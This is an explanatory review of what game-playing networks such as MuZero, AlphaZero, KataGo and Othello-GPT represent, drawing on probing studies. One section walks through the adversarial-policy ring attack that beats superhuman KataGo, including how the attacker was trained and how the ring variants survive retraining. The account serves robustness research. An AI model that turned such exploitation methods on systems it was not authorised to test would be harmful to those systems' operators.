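MuZero is the best-known agent built on this idea. Like AlphaZero, it plays Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead, but it searches inside a model that it has learned instead of using the rules. It consists of three functions:

- The representation function h turns an observation into a latent state: z = h(o).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (r, z′) = g(z, a).
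- The prediction function f takes a latent state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of value: (p, v) = f(z).

Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. MuZero encodes the first observation, applies g once for each action that it actually took, and then compares its predictions with the record:

L = Σ (L_reward + L_value + L_policy)

The sum runs over the steps. L_reward measures the error in the predicted reward. L_value compares the estimated value with the rewards that followed plus a later estimate from the search, and L_policy compares p with how often the search tried each action. The loss has no term that compares a prediction with the screen, or that makes a predicted latent state resemble the one h would compute from the real next observation.

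In a very simple task, this training is enough to preserve the designers' variables. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. MuZero's latent state had four numbers, which the researchers projected down to three to plot them. At the start of training, all situations fell in nearly the same place. By the end, they formed a curved sheet on which position and velocity were largely recognisable, though parts of it were stretched or squashed.

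The stretching matched differences in value. Some situations with almost the same position and velocity lie far apart in the latent space, because the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other. This illustrates what training on value does, but MountainCar is an easy case. The network received position and velocity as input, and the value depends on both, so training encouraged it to keep them.

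de Vries and colleagues also compared two paths through the latent space for the same sequence of moves. One came from encoding each real observation with h, the other from encoding only the first and then applying g. The two paths should have coincided, but they ran through completely different regions. A probe trained on observed situations might therefore fail on predicted ones, even if both contain the car's position.

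### How accurate is the model?

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model really is value-equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. To measure the error for a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards that the real game gave:

error = |Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ|, for k = 0 to h − 1

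For short sequences chosen by MuZero itself, the error was close to zero. It grew with sequence length, even within the lengths used in training (10 steps, or 5 in Breakout). So the model was not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

MuZero's model was less accurate for policies other than its own. The researchers ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. The researchers also saved each agent's model at several points in training and used it to evaluate the policies that the same agent had at other points. Each model was most accurate about the policy the agent had when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about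 the later, better policies. The effect was less visible in Breakout, possibly because the sequences there were short.

This matters for planning, because an agent can't use its model to find a better way of playing if the model evaluates that way of playing wrongly. In a further test, He and colleagues removed p, which steers the search towards familiar actions, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. This free search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than with the real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In ordinary use, p keeps the search close to actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

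The frozen Pong simulators showed a similar pattern, working better with their own agents' policies than with new ones. A model that has to be right only about the agent's usual play needs little information about where an object such as the ball would go after moves the agent never makes.

### Drawing what MuZero predicts

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the latent states more directly by adding a decoder that redraws the screen or board from them. They trained MuZero this way on two board games and three Atari games. The decoder's error also trained the rest of the network, so these agents were under more pressure than an ordinary MuZero to keep what is on the screen.

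The table compares their strength with that of agents trained without a decoder, and describes the pictures decoded from real observations late in training. The board game scores are Elo ratings. A lead of 89 points, as in Go, corresponds to winning about 62% of games.

| Game | With decoder | Without | Decoded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 by 9 | 1,089 | 1,000 | stones accurate |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 1,049 | 1,000 | mostly accurate, a few blurred stones |
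| Breakout | 359 | 383 | ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | moving figures unclear |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | ball blurred |

When the model predicted ahead, the pictures of the boards stayed good for a few steps but were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero learns better latent states when the observations are visually simple.

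That may be true, but the missing ball in Breakout is weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. An agent that scores 359 must be returning the ball. The decoder learns from pixel errors, so leaving out a small ball adds little to its loss, as it would for any other network trained on pictures. A stone on a 9 by 9 board fills one of 81 points, or 1.2% of the board, about 50 times the ball's share of the screen in Pong. The contrast between board games and Atari could therefore come largely from the decoder. Probing the latent state for the ball's position would help settle this.

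The experiments show that better pictures don't necessarily mean better play. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied how much the decoder's error counted in training. With a weight of 1, the pictures were mostly wrong and the agent scored 384. Raising the weight to 25 made the pictures much better, but the agent scored 359.

In Gomoku, MuZero's search does not detect the end of a game, so it sometimes continues past the winning move or places a stone on an occupied point. The decoded boards for these impossible positions are blurry. But when the researchers continued 500 games past the end, the predicted value still matched the true result for about 10 more steps. The latent state still recorded who had won after it stopped describing a possible board, and the winner is all that a network trained on value needs at that point.

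The search also averages many predicted values, so an error in any one of them does less harm. In Go, the average was much more accurate than a single prediction. Giving the search more simulations made the agents stronger in both board games and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations, which suggests that the errors eventually add up.

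### Dust and wear in a jet engine

Training objectives are hard to compare fairly in most games because the agents also differ in their networks and in what they see. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a workshop paper from 2026, compares two objectives in TurboSens, a simulator of a turbofan engine whose true condition is available for probing. That condition has two parts, slow wear and fouling, which is the buildup of dust and deposits on the engine's components. Fouling masks the wear in the noisy sensor readings, and the agent can remove the fouling through maintenance.

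PPO tracked the fouling, which the agent has to react to, and discarded the wear. The other objective, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns without rewards by predicting its own latent states instead of the raw observations. It recovered the wear better than PPO but did not track the fouling.

The PPO result is what we would expect from the acting standard. The JEPA result is more surprising, since a network that predicts observations should need both parts. JEPA may differ because it never has to reproduce the observations, so it can reduce its error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. Fouling may be hard to predict because it disappears suddenly whenever the agent cleans the engine. If so, "learning by prediction" covers objectives with quite different minimums, and what a network keeps depends heavily on what it has to predict.

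Another agent combined the two methods, with a PPO policy trained on top of a frozen encoder that had been trained with JEPA. It earned as much as an agent trained with PPO throughout, and its encoder retained more about the wear. But the encoder appeared to have discarded information about the fouling, which the policy would have been unable to recover. Perhaps the encoder still represented the fouling in a form that the probes missed, or perhaps the agent could do well without that information.

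In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared robot policies with and without future prediction, which might seem to test the same split on a larger scale. Three of their seven policies go straight from images and instructions to actions, while the other four also learn to predict what will happen. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that are rarely active, and classified each feature as memorised, reactive or predictive. Predictive features point to later states or actions.

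They made up 0.3% to 1.2% of the features in the policies without prediction and 2.0% to 59.8% in those with it. The top figure comes from a part of one network with only 92 active features. Some of the difference also follows from the networks' design, because the predictive policies have a separate stream of activity for the future. If we compare only the activity that represents the current scene, the range is 0.3% to 1.2% without prediction and 2.7% to 17.0% with it, a smaller but still clear gap.

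The policies also differed in behaviour. Two of the predictive policies, Cosmos and VLA-JEPA, disturbed objects they weren't supposed to touch far less than any direct policy did. FastWAM, which also learns to predict but doesn't predict while acting, was hardly better than the direct policies.

Mai and colleagues classified features by how they relate to time and did not test which physical quantities each network had kept or lost, so their results don't show the turbofan split. The seven policies also differ in much more than their objectives, and the researchers call the evidence associative. At most, it fits the general idea that prediction training changes what a network contains.

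### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

An agent trained on reward seems to need to keep very little information about its environment, but it must keep more if it has to achieve many different goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained.

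The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of what happens next don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the state completely.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly, without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action there", or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must satisfy

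P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The theorem says that someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability. For small δ and large n, the error |P̂ − P| is at most on the order of

δ/√n + 1/n

The proof relies on either-or goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If the robot chooses well, its choice shows which option is more likely to work. Carefully designed choices of this kind show the probabilities themselves.

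Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to step forward, and we don't know how often it succeeds. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by making at most k successful steps in 10 tries or by making more than k, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot commits to the more likely one. If it chooses "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7", then the chance of a successful step must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the same method would give a range about 0.01 wide. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

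The requirement of several steps is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals with its next action, its choices may carry no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

They tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

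The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary Pong agent, because such an agent has only one goal. For the same reason, the theorem is compatible with MuZero's inaccurate model. MuZero is trained on a single reward in each game, and nothing in that training requires it to predict what would follow from play that serves another goal. Even an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can represent rare events inaccurately, since the estimate for an unlikely transition can be off by many times its true probability.

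### Why a model of transitions need not contain a ball

The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices contain enough information to calculate how likely each state is to follow another. It doesn't guarantee that capable agents will share our concepts. The theorem would hold even if the states were just numbered from 1 to a million, so it doesn't require the network to divide them into a ball and two paddles.

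In Pong, one network might store the heights of the ball and the paddle, while another stores the ball's height and the difference between the two heights. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so the two networks could make identical predictions and choose identical actions. A third network could store the same information in a form that no linear probe would recover. The theorem applies equally to all three because it depends only on what the agent does.

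The experimenter supplies the designers' terms by stating the goals in terms of a list of states and reading off the probabilities for the same list. An agent that can meet these goals must respond correctly to the designers' descriptions, but the theorem assumes this ability and does not explain how the agent gets it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

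The model may also contain too little information about causes. If two quantities change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one influences the other. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in its usual environment without knowing which does. That knowledge becomes necessary when the environment changes, and in earlier work Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. The altered Atari games involve changes of this kind, so an agent could meet every condition of the 2025 theorem in ordinary Pong and still lose when the opponent is altered to stand still.

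## Do self-taught players of chess, Hex and Go share human concepts?

The input to a program that plays chess, Hex or Go already marks where each piece or stone is, whereas an Atari agent has to find the ball among thousands of pixels. AlphaZero's chess input is a stack of 8 by 8 grids of numbers. For each position, twelve of these grids mark the squares of both sides' kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. A probe that recovered a knight's square from the network would therefore show very little about what the network had learned.

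The rules of chess, Hex and Go don't mention most of the concepts people use to play them, such as a threat, a safe king, or a group of stones that the opponent can no longer capture. A program that only plays against itself isn't taught these concepts by people, but it might still learn them because they help it win. Probes of self-taught programs do find a lot that resembles human concepts. However, KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, badly misjudged a kind of position that amateurs can read correctly.

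### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues define a concept broadly, as any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, while mobility returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of their concepts come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions using a human-written formula with separate terms for material (the value of the pieces), king safety, mobility, threats and other features. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

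The researchers trained sparse linear probes on each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, at many points in a training run of one million steps. For concepts with a continuous score, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 new ones. All the positions came from human games, so the test stayed the same while AlphaZero changed. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw input instead of the network's activity, and others to predict random numbers. The network at the start of training is another control, because it is still almost random.

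The probes for Stockfish's total score, which measures who stands better and by how much, did very badly at first. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps on they reached an R² above 0.75 after the network's tenth block. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run produced very similar results.

A match with Stockfish's total score is limited evidence of shared concepts. AlphaZero is trained to predict who will win, so any strong version of it should roughly agree with Stockfish about who is ahead. Narrower concepts are more informative. For example, probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose in each later part of the network. This suggests that the network itself computes some of the opponent's possible moves before the tree search begins.

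McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result from a list of concept values c:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and the weights w show how much each concept contributes. Material began to contribute at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the usual values of the pieces after about 128,000 steps.

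The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw the other results. In his view, the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions and the one from 32,000 steps did not. He thought the next two versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king.

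### Where AlphaZero and Stockfish disagree

In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe for the total score gave White a much higher score than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe apparently reflected a slightly different measure of a good position, suited to AlphaZero's search.

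After about 100,000 training steps, AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish's material score fell in the later layers. Probe accuracy for threats peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in intermediate calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also value material differently, since Stockfish's score adjusts the value of the pieces to the position.

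The researchers caution that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept in human games, and that testing it on more human games wouldn't reveal the error. They also didn't change the network's activity to see whether its moves would change, so the evidence is correlational.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. Suppose that 64 numbers, one for each square, mark a queen that the opponent can capture. A probe needs all 64 to detect every such queen, but the penalty on its weights may limit it to the squares where these captures are most common. This could explain why many of the concepts with low scores involve pawns, which are numerous and spread across the board. A concept such as threats combines facts with a judgment of how much each one matters, so a low score could also mean that AlphaZero detects the same threats as Stockfish but weighs them differently.

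### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

Lovering and colleagues went further in Hex, testing whether an AlphaZero agent could use the concepts they probed for. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The best-known pattern is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

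The Hex agent that Lovering and colleagues studied had to learn even the layout of its 9 by 9 board, because its network received the cells as a list that didn't show which were neighbours. They compared the weights that the network's first layer assigned to each cell. By the 15th of 20 saved versions, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board.

The researchers chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. Seven are patterns that help one side, such as the bridge. The other two are kinds of cell that nobody should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever player takes it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

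Linear probes detected most of the concepts far better on real boards than on scrambled ones. This difference, called selectivity, was smaller for dead and captured cells. It was also small for ladders, in which one player chases the other along an edge, but probably for a different reason. Ladders can appear in so few places that a probe can recognise them even on a scrambled board.

Lovering and colleagues built boards on which the agent had to respond correctly or lose, to test whether it could use the concepts in play. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells and the agent must fill the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It did worse at avoiding dead and captured cells, filling one in 25% of the tests.

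Filling a dead cell wastes a move, but a player who is already winning can waste moves and still win. The agent's reward depends only on who wins, not on how quickly. In one position where Black was certain to win, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. People find dead cells useful because they can stop thinking about them, but training did little to reward this agent for distinguishing them from other harmless moves.

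The agent began to pass the tests with tree search before its network could pass them alone, and before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first and that the network then learns it by training to imitate the search. This is plausible, but a single mistake on the test boards would lose the game, so a search could find the right reply by trying the alternatives, without anything like the concept of a bridge. The network's later success without search is therefore better evidence that it learned the pattern.

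The probes detected patterns already connected to the edges of the board, as well as bridges and other patterns in the middle, where they help only in the long run. The tests used only patterns connected to the edges, so they don't show whether the agent uses a bridge to build up a position. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could treat all these tests as cases of stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain. They also didn't check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake there.

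### Concepts that people lacked

A probe for a human concept can't find a concept that people don't have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method for finding such concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to chess grandmasters.

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 Elo points stronger than the other, a large gap at this level of play.
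2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search liked best with lines that it rejected. They looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ after every move t. Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity along a rejected one. The vector stands for something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)
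3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the vector, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a vector only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter is indirect because it compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games. It could therefore pass an idea that a grandmaster already knows but that rarely appears in recorded play.

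Schut and colleagues first checked the method on known themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by idea. When they pushed the network's activity along the vector for a theme, AlphaZero solved more of that theme's puzzles. Vectors that did better on held-out positions produced larger gains. This test is more convincing than Zhang's pushes on IRIS because it checks whether the output changes in the right way. But the solution to a puzzle is also a good move, so a push that improved AlphaZero's play in general could have had the same effect.

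Four leading grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and attempted a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
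| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In total, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to move White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen in one later variation. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

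All four grandmasters improved, but the experiment had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general preferences rather than particular concepts. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the chosen examples worked much better. A similar comparison with people would make the result much stronger. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

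The new concepts were partly familiar. Schut and colleagues say that using a bishop to provoke a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and that the planned queen sacrifice is more unusual. They think AlphaZero differs from people mostly in how it combines ideas and when it applies them, with less weight on material and more on space and active pieces. The method makes this finding more likely, because it keeps only concepts that a linear vector can capture and another network can quickly learn.

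### Do deeper layers become "alien"?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It isn't self-taught, since its makers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best method was about 80–85% accurate in layers 2 and 5, but its accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do, while deeper ones drift towards "alien representations".

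They also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table averages the reported accuracies over the six concepts.

| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
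| Sparse concept vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy from the first column to the second as 10–20%, and take it as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns. In their figures, the average drop is only seven or eight percentage points, and just four of the 18 comparisons show a drop of ten points or more. But accuracy fell in all 18, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

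The drop may still come from the probes rather than the model. Each probe in the first two rows fits weights for 1,024 numbers, but the standard puzzle collection has only about 100 examples of each theme. A probe could easily pick up incidental features of standard games along with the concept. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the model represented control of the center the same way in both games. Training the probes on Chess960 avoids this problem but leaves only about 32 examples of each concept, which may be why those scores are also low. A larger set of labelled positions would help show whether the drop comes from the probes or the model.

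The model's play is better evidence of brittleness. It is rated about 2,750 in standard chess, but Lomasov and colleagues report that it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. So it seems to depend on familiar positions, though the weaker play doesn't show that its grasp of these six concepts fails.

The fall in deeper layers may be due to where the first two probes read the model's activity, which is the point from which the model computes a move's value. Late in the network, the activity there has to support little besides that output. The model could use control of the center to evaluate a move and then no longer need to record it, which is how McGrath and colleagues interpret similar drops in AlphaZero. The third probe reads the activity for the whole position, and its accuracy also declined with depth. But it was the least accurate method even on standard chess, so its decline is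 weak evidence about what the deeper layers contain.

Lomasov and colleagues also claim that networks become less human-like as they optimise for performance. Comparing layers of one network can't establish this, because a deeper layer isn't a stronger player. That would require comparing weaker and stronger versions of a network, and in AlphaZero many human concepts became easier to decode as training went on. The drop with depth isn't universal either. Schut and colleagues' vectors for themes from the same puzzle collection still separated 92% of held-out cases in AlphaZero's 19th layer and 90% in the part that chooses moves. The networks and tests differ somewhat, but it seems premature to call the deeper layers "alien".

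### Rings of stones in Go

Go provides a much clearer case of a strong program that departs from human understanding. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe.

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. According to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), experts had thought even one win would be a good result for Shin.

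In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

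The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned this strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones.

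To see what goes wrong inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared its activity on two positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, that differed by a single stone. The activity was fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels (sets of numbers covering the whole board) differed strongly in layer 26. They also examined a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. In these channels, the later version's activity on the complete ring differed from the original's in much the same way that breaking the ring had changed the original's activity.

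These channels are probably involved in the mistake, but the comparison doesn't prove that they cause it. One way to test this would be to patch their activity from the broken ring into the complete one and see whether KataGo's estimate improves.

The result also complicates a claim in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) that leading Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. If some channels respond differently when a ring closes, a probe might well be able to detect rings. KataGo may represent the shape and still wrongly evaluate whether the stones are safe.

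### How far did retraining help?

If KataGo's only problem were a lack of experience with rings, training it on them should fix the problem. In December 2022, its developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move.

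The defence was much weaker against attackers that kept learning. When Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new network, it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions. They also trained one network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built another Go program with a different type of network. The table shows how often the ring attacks succeeded.

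| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a clean trend. Retraining made attacks harder, but every defended program remained vulnerable to some form of the ring attack. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. The variants of the attack differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues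 say people find all of them easy to handle.

The vision transformer helps narrow down the cause of the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but this one had the same weakness. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer when it used 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues report is more robust but still vulnerable.

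Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side tries to exploit a ring. A method of judging groups that fails only on rings would then do almost no harm to the program's results in training, just as following the opponent's paddle does almost no harm to a Pong agent's score while the paddle follows the ball.

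The weakness may well have outlasted these experiments. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that the champion Ke Jie had described beating top Go programs with deliberately silly, chaotic play, even when the program had a nine-stone head start. This is an anecdote, and the report doesn't mention rings or identify the versions that lost. The most recent careful measurements here are of the May 2024 network.

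A probe trained to read from KataGo whether a group is safe would probably have missed the problem if it had been tested on positions from human games. Large rings are rare in such games, so the probe could have scored very well while KataGo misjudged nearly every ring. KataGo's network is also trained to predict which player will own each point on the board, a target close to the human concept of safety. This didn't prevent the mistake, presumably because the training positions contained so few rings.

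## Do networks trained on game records track the board as people describe it?

Networks trained on game records learn to predict the next move rather than to win, so they aren't players in the way that AlphaZero is. They are useful here because researchers know the true board after every move but give the network only a list of moves. AlphaZero's input, by contrast, marks where every piece is.

Probes recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, the best-studied of these networks, though not in the terms researchers first tried. The network seems to compute the board with many small rules rather than one general procedure. Related networks sometimes recover only as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves.

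### Predicting legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip several times, so you can't tell its current colour just from who played it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello games written as lists of squares. They didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares are neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after championship games, and 93.29% without training. When the researchers removed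 every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games don't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For the network trained on random games, the best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% for an untrained network. Since this probe did badly on the untrained network, its own power can't explain its low error on the trained one.

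The network uses this board to predict moves. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the network's activity until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, versus 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that legal play can't produce, with 0.06 errors versus 2.59.

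### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board from the network very accurately, although Li and colleagues had concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. They labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". This raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%.

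The table shows how the labels of the four central squares change over the first two moves of a game. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Square | Start, Black to move | Black has played C5, White to move | White has played E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | white, yours | black, yours | black, mine |
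| E4 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, mine | black, yours | white, yours |

Black's move flips D5 and White's move flips E5. Each move also changes whose turn it is, so a disc that doesn't flip switches between "mine" and "yours", while a disc that flips keeps its label because its colour changes too.

The two descriptions translate exactly. Let colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let turn be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

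owner = colour × turn

where owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Multiplying by turn again gives back the colour. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't generally do this multiplication, but a nonlinear probe can. This explains why the first linear probes failed even though the information was there. The translation requires knowing whose turn it is, and counting moves doesn't always reveal this, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the game record doesn't mark the pass.

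Even the 75% was less impressive than it looks. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed the colours at random would be right about 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes correcting for this by measuring

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple facts about the input predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. Garg applies this idea to four influential probing studies, including one on the Othello board, and finds that some of their claims hold while the input text largely explains others. As a rough illustration, with a floor of 76% and a ceiling of 100% (the moves determine the board completely), the linear black-and-white probe recovers essentially none of the difference, and the "mine" and "yours" probe recovers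 (99.6 − 76) / (100 − 76) ≈ 98% of it.

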